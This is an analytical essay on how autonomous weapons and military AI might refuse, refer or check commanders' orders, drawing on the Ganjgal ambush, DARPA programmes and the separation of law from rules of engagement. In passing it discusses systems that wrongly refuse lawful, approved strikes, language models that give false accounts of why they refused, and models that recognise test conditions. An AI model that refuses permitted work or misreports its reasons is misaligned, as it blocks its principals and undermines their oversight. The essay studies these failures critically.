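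The two colonels who ran that investigation found that the directive did not cause the inadequate artillery support. According to Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a McClatchy report, they found that the commander of the base responsible for the operation was on leave and the deputy was elsewhere. The senior officers present, two majors, kept leaving the operations centre, and a captain from the night shift ran it for more than four hours after the shooting started. Gunners fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and nobody authorised another from 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m.

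Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010), the military's own summary, also attributes the delay partly to poor planning, because the right people were absent when staff planned fire and air support. *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010) quotes the finding that a fire support sergeant and an air controller tried to help early on, but higher echelons overruled them.

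The investigation doesn't rule out that the rules played a part. One of the majors gave "proximity to the village" as a reason for refusing fire, along with garbled radio messages, incomplete requests and not knowing where friendly troops were. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) says officers were probably more worried about hitting their own side than about hitting civilians. But Amore quotes the investigators' finding that leaders in the battle thought the rules were constraining support, although one of the reprimanded officers denied feeling constrained.

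Both explanations may be partly right. The public text of McChrystal's directive let commanders protect their troops if they had no other effective option, and men pinned down by machine guns seem to qualify. But an officer who remembered only "no artillery near villages" would have refused anyway. In that case, the directive contributed to the deaths because the officer remembered it incompletely. Software is better than a tired captain at remembering exceptions, provided someone has entered them along with the prohibitions.

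The decision about the helicopter is more worrying for anyone designing a machine that enforces rules. An officer refused to send a gunship that was minutes away because the requests had not come through brigade headquarters and the aircraft was assigned to another operation. The investigators called the refusal "technically correct on procedural grounds" and "devastating in its consequences", and thought it highly probable that four of the Americans died during the hour or more before air support arrived.

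A machine that enforced the approval procedure would have given the same answer as that officer, only faster. The procedure existed so that someone with authority could weigh one operation against another, and that person was missing at Ganjgal. Truthout's *Probes Overlook McChrystal's Role in Costly Afghan Battles* criticises the investigation for leaving out the operation at Barg-e Matal, which had taken the deputy commander away. If absent leaders were a key failure, the decision that sent one of them elsewhere also matters.

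### Referring the order to someone who can approve it

Passive, active and preventative refusal all leave the person who gave the order to decide what happens next. That is reasonable if the captain has typed the wrong coordinates, but if the captain lacks the authority to give the order, the drone needs to contact the person who has it.

When a drone refers a strike, it holds fire, sends the request to the general who can approve it, and tells the captain that it has done so. If the general would approve nine out of ten such requests, referral delays those nine strikes and stops the tenth, whereas refusal would block all ten. Nobody has the power to approve an order to shoot prisoners, so the drone should refuse it outright rather than ask for permission. It may also report the order.

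Referral also answers the objection that a senior officer could waive the rule at once. If the general can waive it with one radio call, the drone can request the waiver. The captain could also request it, and in a well-run unit usually would, so the drone's check matters when the captain forgets to ask or doesn't want to hear the answer.

Outdated rules are a harder problem. If the general raised the cut-off an hour ago and the drone missed the message, the drone will refer a strike that no longer needs approval. This wastes a few minutes, but the general's reply will reveal the error. If the drone simply refused, the error might go uncorrected for much longer. But if the general has tightened the rules, a drone using the old ones won't refer strikes that now need approval. Expiry limits like AULA's reduce this risk, but they lead to more referrals whenever an update is late.

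Referrals often need a fast answer. The Cove, an Australian Army website, discusses AI-recommended strikes that commanders must decide on in under 90 seconds. The general could name deputies in advance and authorize each to approve certain strikes, with the drone moving to the next deputy if one doesn't answer within 20 seconds. But if the drone refers too many strikes, the deputies may start approving requests without reading them.

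The right of self-defence limits what referral can do. Rules of engagement generally don't restrict that right, so a system that holds fire for policy reasons while friendly troops are under attack is misapplying the rules it is meant to enforce. Amore argues that commanders may tailor the rules to their objectives but never at the expense of self-defence. Designers could let any commander in contact with the enemy lift the policy limits by declaring self-defence, while keeping the legal checks in place. At Ganjgal, such a declaration would have removed the policy objection "too close to the village", but it would still have been necessary to know where the friendly troops were.

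Some commanders will stretch this exception. The drone could ask which unit is in danger and from what, record the answer and send it to the general while the strike goes ahead. This would discourage false claims without making an honest platoon leader wait.

### When nobody answers

If the link to the general fails, the drone has to either hold fire or obey the captain. Losing the link doesn't give the captain the general's authority, so the drone should hold fire by default if the strike needs the general's approval.

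Grimal and Pollard reach a different answer in their most extreme scenario. A president orders a nuclear attack during a war, a submarine commander receives the order, and then all communications fail. The machine on board may suspect that a later message has cancelled the launch. Grimal and Pollard prefer passive refusal here, in which the machine gives the commander "a word of caution" and leaves the decision to a human.

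The submarine commander already has an order from the person entitled to give it, but it is unclear whether that order still stands. In the farm compound case, the general has never approved the strike, so passive refusal would let the captain make a decision that the rules don't allow captains to make. Even on the submarine, a warning seems weak protection given the damage a mistaken launch would do.

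Holding fire can also lead to deaths, since the mortar crew may shell the road again while the drone waits. The general should therefore decide before the mission what happens if the link fails. One option is to approve a retained rule for a fixed period, allowing the captain to order strikes expected to kill up to two civilians if headquarters has been silent for 30 minutes. Another is to allow nothing beyond self-defence. With either option, the drone enforces the general's decision instead of guessing what it would be, but the first gives a captain who wants to strike quickly a reason to leave the radio unrepaired.

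### The farm compound

The captain's order passes the first two stages of the robot rules of engagement, because the drone can verify the captain's identity and the force's lawyers consider the strike lawful. It fails the third stage because of the casualty cut-off.

| Response | What the drone does first | If the captain insists | If the general approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive refusal | Warns the captain about the cut-off | Fires | Fires |
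| Active refusal | Rejects the order | Unclear | Accepts a new order |
| Preventative refusal | Rejects the order and blocks similar ones | Stays blocked | Stays blocked until someone removes the safeguard |
| Referral | Holds the strike and asks the general | Keeps holding | Fires if the facts are unchanged |

The uncertain entry comes from Grimal and Pollard's definition, which lets the captain give a similar order after an active refusal. They don't explain whether the new order would face the same checks. If it did, the drone would reject it too. If it didn't, the captain could get around the refusal by repeating the order.

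If the drone refers the strike, it might tell the captain, "This strike needs the general's approval because two civilians are likely to die. I have sent the request." It shouldn't call the strike unlawful. The general would receive the target's location, the latest image, the casualty estimate, the lawyers' assessment and the time of dusk. The general would also need to know that the crew is not firing, because that makes it safer to wait.

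The drone keeps watching in the meantime. If the family walks out of the compound and away from danger, the estimate falls to zero and the captain can order the strike without the general's approval. If the crew starts firing at a patrol on the road, the patrol's commander can declare self-defence. If the general approves two expected deaths and a neighbour then arrives with a child, the approval no longer covers the strike. The drone would have to hold fire again, check whether four expected deaths would still be lawful, and go back to the general with the new number.

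## Refusing what defeats the commander's intent

If the general approves the strike on the farm compound, it will be lawful and within the rules of engagement. It could still turn the village against the force, which the commander wanted to avoid. A system built to serve the commander's intent would have to consider that risk before firing.

### Departing from an order to serve its purpose

Under mission command, an order normally gives a unit a task and the reason for it, such as "hold the bridge so that the supply column can cross by noon". If a flood destroys the bridge at ten, a lieutenant who stays to guard the ruins follows the wording of the order but does not help the column cross. The lieutenant should look for a ford instead. Armies allow this because the lieutenant can see the flood and the commander who wrote the order could not.

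A lieutenant with a working radio should ask first. Without one, the lieutenant may change the method but not the purpose, and must report the change as soon as possible, since another unit may be planning to shell the ford.

A machine that refuses an order because the order would defeat the commander's intent should offer another way to achieve that intent. For example, a lieutenant who merely abandoned a bridge that a column needed to cross would leave the column stranded.

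### What a machine would need

The machine first needs a statement of purpose it can apply. "Without turning the village against the force" doesn't specify how much anger is too much. AULA would store intent as clauses that software can apply, but someone still has to supply that detail. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on directives for autonomous weapons, lists skills commanders would need, including conveying intent to machines and reasoning about complex hypothetical scenarios. The general could, for example, decide before the mission whether to open the road an hour late if the delay would save a civilian.

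The machine also needs a model of the situation that covers the road, the mortar crew, the family and the villagers' likely reaction. Software agents built on language models can already plan from a broad purpose. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes an agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It could divide this order into surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder those tasks when a new aircraft appeared on radar. With older planning software, people had to list such goals in advance.

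Finally, the machine must distinguish between refusing because the situation has changed and refusing merely because its training inclines it to. Designers could require it to name a relevant fact the commander didn't know when giving the order. The captain already knows about the family in the farm compound, so their presence wouldn't qualify, but the later arrival of 20 villagers for a funeral would.

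A system that tends to refuse orders could still use any new fact as an excuse. Testers could check for this in simulation by reversing the fact. For example, if a drone cites a funeral when it refuses an order, and still refuses after the mourners have left, the funeral was not its real reason.

### What DARPA has measured

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded two programmes that bear on this problem. The call for proposals for one of them, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked researchers to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is for it. It calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the programme. But it bases the measurements on five Defense Department principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and none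 of these is specifically about the commander's intent.

DARPA had awarded seven ASIMOV contracts by December 2024 (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a DARPA-funded scoring method. A weapon gets a number for legal compliance, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the legal minimum. It can also get a letter for exceeding that minimum, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm below what the law allows. The researchers include commander's intent among the values they want to assess, but neither the number nor the letter measures it.

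In May 2026, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of a simulated drone. The paper credits DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but the team includes staff from Kitware and Duality Robotics, and Duality AI (2025) announced that the two companies were working together on ASIMOV. The researchers put the drone through 215 versions of a mission to find and report military assets, such as a mobile radar. It recognised both military targets and civilians well, and it usually completed the mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

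The drone could identify civilians without changing its actions in response. At the farm compound, a similar system might open the road and score well for completing the mission, but fail the part of the commander's intent that concerned the village.

The scores can also mislead, because a drone's score can rise when it fails a test. Its score for a group of tests is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed. In a worked example, a drone passes tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest test and its score rises to 50, so a commander who saw only the scores would prefer that run. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 percent.

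The other programme, In the Moment, is for decisions that have no agreed right answer (DARPA, 2022). Its first phase dealt with medics deciding which casualties to treat first. Researchers measured how individual medics made these choices, then adjusted language models to choose in the same way.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that 64 military medical staff, when they had to delegate to either an adjusted AI or an ordinary one, chose the adjusted AI 85 percent of the time. The staff also trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22. The second phase extends the work to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

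A medic's way of making decisions is distinct from an operation's purpose, and may be unlawful. The researchers measured, among other traits, how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An AI that accurately imitates a medic could therefore earn that medic's trust while breaking the law.

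None of these results measures whether a machine can recognise that an order would defeat a commander's intent.

### Intent as a ground for refusal

A commander's intent can require more restraint than the rules of engagement do. A drone following General McChrystal's intent in Afghanistan, for example, might have held back from a permitted strike because the strike would have lost the force more local support than the target was worth.

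But the commander's intent can also be a reason to use more force. A drone focused on opening the road by dusk might object when the captain told it to hold fire. Designers would have to let the system use intent to restrict attacks but never to authorise them.

No sensor can measure a village's loyalty the way the drone can count the vehicles using the road at dusk. The ISAF study that linked civilian deaths to 14 weeks of increased attacks gives some reason to expect a bad reaction. But its finding is an average over many incidents, and these villagers might hate the mortar crew for hiding among them.

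People misread intent too, even after years in the same army. In 2010 General Petraeus banned the extra restrictions that some officers had imposed, but those officers presumably thought they were carrying out McChrystal's intent. If a machine misread intent, every copy of it would make the same mistake.

Davidovic thinks language-model agents make this problem worse because they reinterpret a commander's intent as they work. An agent might treat an area as safe, then retrieve a record of a similar radar pattern that preceded an ambush and change its plan. An operator might not be able to tell whether the agent had based the change on useful information or made a mistake. Davidovic argues that such agents leave too little room for human judgement when they combine sensor data or manage a battle in which people may die. She considers a ban on these uses unrealistic.

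Mission command deliberately lets subordinates interpret intent and act on their own initiative, and a lieutenant also remembers the last ambush. But a commander can train with the lieutenant for months and question the lieutenant afterwards, and a court-martial can try the lieutenant for a crime. Davidovic's objection is weaker if the agent can use its reading of intent only to pause a strike and ask, because a person still decides whether to attack. The objection still applies, though, because the same agent may have chosen which images that person sees.

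A commander's purpose can also be unlawful. If a commander wanted to drive villagers out by starving them, a system that served this intent would refuse an order to let food lorries through, because the food would help the villagers stay. To avoid this, the system would have to check that the purpose was lawful before using it to judge orders.

### When two commanders want different things

The captain wants to silence the mortar, while the general wants an open road and a village that still tolerates the force. Under mission command, the captain's aim should serve the general's. Armies teach soldiers the intent of commanders two levels up partly so that they can notice when their immediate commander's aim doesn't serve it.

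The general's purpose therefore takes priority, but it is less clear who should decide whether the strike would defeat it. The drone can check a casualty cut-off against a document. To enforce the general's intent, it would have to act on its own forecast over the captain's, and the captain may have spoken to the village elders that morning. If the drone refused every time their forecasts differed, the captain would no longer be in command of it.

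The drone could instead explain its concern and let the captain answer. If the captain still wanted to go ahead, the drone could send both views to the general. If the general then approved the strike, knowing the risk to relations with the village, that would settle the question, since nobody is better placed to interpret the general's intent. The approval would settle much less if it were based only on the target's location and a casualty estimate.

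### The girl with the goats

Soldiers sometimes hold back when neither the law nor their commander's purpose requires it. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes a case from his service as a US Army Ranger. In spring 2004, his sniper team was watching for Taliban fighters on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked slowly around the team. The soldiers later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio and that she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards, and the gunfight brought out so many villagers that the team had to leave.

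In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre said the soldiers later discussed what they would do differently in a similar situation, and considered detaining a civilian and searching for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes shooting her would have been wrong but legal, because she was taking part in hostilities and the law of war sets no minimum age for a combatant. He says a machine programmed to kill lawful targets would have attacked her.

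Some lawyers would dispute Scharre's view that the law allowed the soldiers to shoot the girl. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance calls for the least harmful means even against lawful targets, which would favour detaining her, but important states and commentators rejected that part. The soldiers certainly showed more restraint than the law required as Scharre understands it. He doesn't say what his team's rules of engagement allowed, so those rules may have required that restraint.

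The commander's intent doesn't explain their restraint either. The team was there to watch for infiltrators, and the girl's report helped end that day's mission. A machine designed only to complete the mission might have treated this as a reason to shoot her. It would have needed a limit independent of the mission's purpose to spare her.

### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that this kind of restraint is a reason to keep people in control of attacks, even if autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. A soldier can always decide not to fire, whether out of compassion, morality or mere whim. Shany and Shereshevsky retell George Orwell's story of holding his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers.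 Killing the man would have been lawful, but Orwell no longer saw him as simply a fascist.

They worry that autonomous weapons would use force against every lawful target, to the full extent the law allows. They also connect choice to human dignity. They argue that while a person controls the weapon, both the attacker and the target can believe that the outcome isn't fixed, but that without that person the killing is predetermined.

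The best reply is that soldiers are also free to kill people they should spare, as some did when they shot their prisoners during Operation Iron Triangle. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, says that anyone who values soldiers' compassion must also count the times they fail to show it and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they value choice itself, apart from the emotions behind it. That answers the objection about compassion, but it does little to answer the objection that the same freedom let soldiers kill their prisoners.

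They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that a machine able to hold back when the law permits force would weaken it, though they doubt that states plan to build one. The letter grades that Arkin and colleagues proposed would at least reward such restraint. Programmed restraint would still follow a script, but it could save a child's life.

Their argument applies less directly to the farm compound, because the captain chooses to order the strike and can cancel it. If the drone can also refuse, the family may survive even if the captain does not cancel the strike.

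### The farm compound

Suppose it is four o'clock, dusk is at seven, and the general has approved the strike. The drone might propose jamming the mortar crew's link to its spotter, watching the compound, and striking if the family leaves or the crew prepares to fire. The captain would first have to check that the rules allow jamming. If the jamming works, traffic could use the road before dusk without anyone in the family dying.

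The captain may know something that would make the drone's proposal fail. For example, the crew may already have worked out the range to a bend in the road, so that it can hit vehicles there without a spotter. The drone should then withdraw the proposal and look for another, such as sending traffic along a different track or using smoke to hide the bend. If the captain had already considered and rejected all of these, the drone would have no new fact to offer and no good case for refusing on grounds of intent.

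If the family is still at home at half past six and nothing else has worked, the force may have to choose between opening the road on time and keeping the village's goodwill. The general asked for both without ranking them, so the drone should ask which matters more.

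## How law and changeable rules get mixed up in one system, and how to keep them apart

The general can decide whether the open road matters more than the village's goodwill, and can raise the casualty cut-off by radio, but cannot make an unlawful strike lawful. A system that checks the captain's orders must therefore keep legal rules separate from the policy layer, which contains the restrictions that authorities can add or remove.

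Conflation means treating a legal rule and a policy rule as the same kind of rule, so that a change to one counts as a change to the other. Depending on the system's design, this mistake can lead a drone to attack a hospital or refuse strikes that its commanders have properly approved.

### What a system may do at a given moment

Let L be the set of lawful actions and R(t) the set of actions that the rules of engagement permit at time t. The system may take only the actions that are in both sets, A(t):

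A(t) = L ∩ R(t)

A message from the general changes R(t) and leaves L as it was.

L here covers the law of armed conflict and basic prohibitions such as the law against murder. It excludes the soldier's duty to obey, because in some countries including that duty would make every policy restriction part of L. L also depends on the facts. If the mortar crew in the farm compound surrenders, a strike on it becomes unlawful even though no treaty has changed. R(t) must include self-defence, which mission rules generally do not restrict.

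Drafters try to permit only lawful actions, but even a well-drafted rule will cover some strikes that turn out to be unlawful in the circumstances at the time, so R(t) does not lie entirely inside L. If it did, the legal check would never change an answer, and a designer short of time might leave it out.

### Ten possible strikes

In an invented example, a force fighting an armed group has ten possible targets. The old rules permit only strikes 1 to 4, on fighters in open country. The general then accepts some risk to civilians so that the force can also hit two mortars inside occupied farm buildings. The force's lawyers consider both strikes proportionate. A tired staff officer drafts a new rule permitting attacks on "any building the group uses", which also covers the group's field hospital.

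| Strike | Target | Lawful? | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Fighters in open country | Yes | Permit | Permit |
| 5 and 6 | Mortars in occupied farm buildings | Yes | Forbid | Permit |
| 7 | A fuel dump near a sensitive border | Yes | Forbid | Forbid |
| 8 | The group's field hospital | No | Forbid | Permit by mistake |
| 9 | A crowded market | No | Forbid | Forbid |
| 10 | Fighters who have surrendered | No | Forbid | Forbid |

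Strikes 1 to 7 are lawful, and the new rules permit strikes 1 to 6 and strike 8. A correct system now allows strikes 1 to 6, which are both lawful and permitted. A system that treats the rules as proof of legality also allows strike 8, which is on a hospital. A system that learned the old rules as law still allows only four strikes, and may tell the captain that strikes 5 and 6 are illegal.

Before the update, all three systems allowed the same four strikes. Someone who had watched them work for a year under the old rules would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Tightening the rules wouldn't have revealed a difference either, because all three systems would have stopped allowing strike 4 if the general had withdrawn permission for it.

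The system that learned the old rules as law refuses to hit the hospital only because those rules happened to forbid the strike. If the drafting mistake had been in the old rules, the system would have learned that the hospital was a lawful target. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it is the safer of the two faulty designs.

Its wrong refusals also do harm. The two mortars keep firing, and operators who are wrongly refused again and again will look for a way to switch refusals off. Abliteration would do that, but it could remove the correct refusals too.

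Some of the soldiers who killed prisoners in Operation Iron Triangle said that the rules of engagement allowed it, although the law of armed conflict forbids killing prisoners. The rules of engagement card issued in Iraq in 2007 could lead a soldier to the opposite mistake of thinking that the law banned attacks that only policy ruled out.

### How the mixing happens

The simplest cause is storing the law and the changeable rules together. Suppose the drone's prohibitions sit in one list: no attacks on hospitals, none near the border, and none expected to kill a civilian. The list doesn't record where each prohibition came from. A message that changes the rules is supposed to state every rule in force, so the software replaces the whole list when new rules arrive. But drafters are also supposed to leave the law out of those messages, so the new list probably won't ban attacks on hospitals,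 even if everyone has followed the drafting advice.

If the shared list is a deny-list and the new version fails to load, the system allows all ten strikes.

Training can mix law and policy even without a list. Suppose a developer trains a model on a year of decisions under the old rules, with strikes like 1 to 4 labeled "approved" and strikes like 5 to 10 labeled "refused". These labels fit a law that forbids all of 5 to 10 just as well as they fit the truth, which is that the law forbids 8 to 10 and the general had forbidden 5 to 7. More examples from the same year wouldn't help, because every refusal would have the same label whatever the reason for it.

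Examples from several periods help a little. If an earlier campaign's rules permitted strikes like 5 and 6, the model could learn that such strikes can be lawful, assuming that those rules were. At best, unlabelled approvals identify the lawful actions that some set of rules once permitted:

L ∩ (R(1) ∪ R(2) ∪ R(3) ∪ …)

This method doesn't work for Strike 7 if no government has ever allowed attacks near the border, because a model would have no approvals from which to learn that such an attack is lawful. A developer needs someone to record the reason for each refusal, and for old decisions that may mean paying lawyers to reconstruct the reason.

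The mistake is harder to notice when the system doesn't explain its refusals. Under the new rules, a correct system refuses strikes on both the fuel dump and the hospital. If it answers only "not permitted" each time, the captain doesn't learn that the government could authorise a strike on the fuel dump but no one could authorise one on the hospital. A captain who gets the fuel dump approved after a phone call may expect another call to work for the hospital. And if a system that has learned the old rules as law refuses strike 5 without giving a reason, the captain will probably assume that the general's message hasn't arrived and ask for it to be resent.

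Separate lists don't help much if one person can edit both. An officer loading a new casualty cut-off late at night could open the wrong file and delete the protection for hospitals. A commander could also order the deletion, and a junior officer with the password might find it hard to refuse.

### Law and policy on paper

People often mix law and policy before either reaches a programmer. Geoffrey Corn and James Schoettler, whose 2015 article on precautions in attack is cited by Grimal and Pollard, warn against presenting policy choices as legal duties. Doing so is tempting because troops may take a restriction more seriously if they think the law requires it.

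When a commander relaxes the restriction, soldiers who have learned that the law forbids any strike expected to kill a civilian will hear that the cut-off for expected civilian deaths is now two. Some will conclude that their commanders are breaking the law, and others that commanders can change it. The second conclusion is more dangerous, because those soldiers may then think that a commander can also lift the ban on killing prisoners.

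Policies on military AI have the same weakness. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven sets of principles, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, NATO and Singapore. Liivoja finds that such principles can mix up legal obligations, the means of complying with them, and what is merely prudent. Several of the principles go beyond what the law of armed conflict requires.

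| Principle | What the law of armed conflict requires | What the principle adds |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Enough understanding of a weapon's effects to take precautions | Records of data, methods and design that auditors can check |
| Reliability | No express duty, but precautions are hard to take with an unreliable weapon | Testing over the system's whole life, and safety for its operators |
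| Governability | The ability to call off an attack that proves unlawful | The ability to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly, even if it breaks no law |
| Harm mitigation | Feasible steps to reduce civilian harm in attacks | Steps against other harms, such as accidents and biased outputs |

Friendly fire shows the difference between law and changeable rules. Liivoja points out that no rule of the law of armed conflict protects a force from its own weapons. An AI system that kept firing on friendly troops would fail the principle of governability without breaching that law. Human rights law may still apply, because courts have indicated that inadequate equipment can violate a soldier's right to life.

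Liivoja's distinction suggests that labelling each stored rule "law" or "policy" would be too crude. Suppose the rules of engagement require a drone to identify a target with two sensors. No treaty requires two sensors, so an editor might label the rule as policy and delete it to save time. But the drone may have no other way to verify its targets, and an attack without verification can't meet the duty of precaution. With a third label, "means of compliance", the editor would know to put another adequate check in place before deleting the rule.

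The right label for a rule can also depend on the weapon, so staff can't safely copy it from one weapon to another. Liivoja notes that the law doesn't specify how much a human must intervene in an attack, and thinks the most one can say is that people must exercise whatever control they need to meet their legal obligations. A rule that a person must approve every launch could therefore be a means of compliance on a drone that confuses tractors with tanks, but pure policy on a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles far out at sea.

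Liivoja recommends that any new international agreement explain how each principle relates to existing law, instead of listing names such as "reliability" and "traceability". The same advice applies to a file of rules for a drone.

### Separate stores and separate editors

Arkin's ethical governor stored constraints from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement in two separate memories, but an operator could override both. Keeping them apart also requires different people to control changes to each set. Mission staff could load and remove rules of engagement but only read the legal constraints. Changing the legal constraints would require both a legal officer and the developer. The software would check every order against both sets and fire only if the order passed both checks.

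In the example, this design handles the drafting mistake without anyone noticing it. The new rules permit the strike on the field hospital, but the legal layer still forbids it, so the system allows six strikes.

The boundary is harder to draw for facts. "Do not attack hospitals" is law, but the drone also needs a list of hospital locations, which may change every day as medics move. If only a lawyer and a distant developer could edit the list, a new clinic might stay unprotected for a week. If any staff officer could edit it, one of them could remove a hospital's protection by deleting its address, without changing the legal rule.

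Any officer should be able to add a protected place to the list at once, because the usual result of a wrong entry is a delayed strike, but deleting one should require evidence and a second person's approval. An enemy who learned of this might report false clinics, so staff would still have to check additions, though they could do so after the place was on the list.

With a language model, the developer can supply the mission's rules as instructions and put the clearest legal prohibitions in a separate program that checks the model's proposed actions. This works for the prohibition on attacking hospitals, but much less well for proportionality. To check proportionality, the separate program may itself have to be a language model, with its own mixture of law and habit.

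### Messages that the drone can check

A rule message should state who issued it, when it takes effect, when it expires and which earlier messages it replaces. It should also carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the drone can confirm who sent the message and detect any changes.

The signature isn't enough by itself, because an enemy who had recorded last month's message could send it again and the signature would still be valid. The drone would have to check serial numbers and reject any message older than the one it is using. It would also need a table of which commanders can change which rules, because a captain could validly sign a change that only a general is allowed to make.

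Lieutenant Lorance's spoken claim that the rules had changed would have failed these checks. But the checks protect only R(t), and only the legal layer can catch an order that is authentic but unlawful.

It is safer to let permissions expire on their own but keep restrictions until a new message removes them. If a permission expires while the drone is out of contact, the drone can stop using it, but if a restriction expires, the drone gains freedom that no one has decided to give it.

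### Refusals that name their source

Under the new rules, a system with labelled rules could give the captain two quite different answers.

For the fuel dump, the system could report that serial 7 of the rules of engagement forbids attacks near the border, and that the defence ministry can change that rule. For the hospital, it could report that the law protects the building and that no commander can approve the strike. It should also tell the captain where to send any evidence that the building isn't a hospital.

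An order can violate both the rules of engagement and the law, as the strike on the hospital would have under the old rules. If the software had stopped at the first violation and reported only a breach of the rules of engagement, the captain might have spent an hour getting the general's approval for a strike that would still be unlawful. The general might also have concluded from the report that policy was the only obstacle. When the software refuses an order, it should therefore list every rule that blocks the order, with the legal ones first.

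The explanation for a refusal has to come from the check that stopped the order, because a language model may give a plausible but false account of why it refused.

Someone might capture the drone or its control tablet, so the message could keep a rule's text secret by giving only the rule's number and the office to call.

### Testing each update

Testers can expose both faulty designs by loading a single set of rules that permits everything into a copy of the system that isn't connected to any weapon. The overlap of L with "everything" is L, so a correct system should allow exactly the lawful strikes.

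| Rules loaded | Correct system | Takes the rules as proof of legality | Learned the old rules as law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New rules | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Rules that permit everything | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Rules that permit nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A result of ten means the system has no working legal check of its own, and a result of four means some old policy is still blocking lawful strikes. Testers who used only the old rules, or only a ban on everything, would have passed all three designs.

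Ten cases are enough to explain the method but not to approve a weapon. A real test would need thousands of cases with small changes to the facts, and lawyers would have to agree on the answers beforehand. Rules that permit everything would also make the test obvious to any model that can recognise one, so testers could mix them with realistic sets of rules that each permit one or two unlawful strikes.

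Rules of engagement can change within hours, so nobody can repeat a year of field trials for each change. A sensible compromise is to run the automated test cases before every change to the rules, which might take minutes, and to repeat the field trials when the developer changes the model or the legal layer.

Some policy changes also deserve a fresh legal review, even if the code stays the same. While the casualty cut-off was zero, the system referred or refused every strike expected to kill a civilian, so its proportionality check never determined whether such a strike went ahead. Once the general raises the cut-off, some of these strikes will depend on that check. Any error that has been in it from the start could then kill civilians, and a review that looked only for software changes would miss it.

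### What American policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A single sentence in it requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. That is fine for an officer who has learned the difference in training, but a programmer could read the sentence as four items to put in one list.

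The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" also mixes law with changeable rules. It includes civilian harm beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The same label could therefore cover an attack on a hospital and a proportionate strike that exceeded the general's cut-off. The label is useful for deciding which accidents to investigate. But if a developer later trained a model on those accident files without separating breaches of law from breaches of changeable rules, the model would have the same problem as the one trained on unlabelled refusals.

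| Remedy | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage and editors | Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity | Which authorised people may edit which rules |
| Authenticated and dated messages | Protection against interference by unauthorised parties | Serial numbers and expiry dates for rules |
| Refusals that name their source | Clear feedback on the system's status, and technology that relevant staff can audit and explain | Whether a refusal has to identify the rule behind it |
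| Tests before updates | Tests of changes to the system, to confirm that critical safety features still work | Whether new rules of engagement count as a change to the system |
| Fresh legal review | Legal review of modifications | Whether a looser rule counts as a modification |

The directive's rules on review come closest to the remedies. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Changing its targets from fighters in open country to mortars in occupied farmhouses might require a new review, but someone would have to notice that a rule of engagement had changed the weapon's job. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the separate legal review.

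The Department of Defense also requires proof that staff can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Commanders want to be able to change the policy layer quickly, but that speed is a risk in the legal layer, because the same tools that let staff fix a fault overnight would let them remove a prohibition just as fast. The department's directive does not distinguish between the two layers.

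It also covers only weapons, so it would not apply to headquarters software that reads orders and flags unlawful ones, even if officers relied on that software before every strike.

According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in use, with closer human control. A change in doctrine or policy could therefore alter what such a weapon does without any change to its code. Tests run only when the code changes would miss this.

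That document is being revised. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, but Blycha and colleagues had seen no public sign of it by November. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Secretary Hegseth on 12 June that he was concerned a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident and get US forces expelled from an ally's bases.

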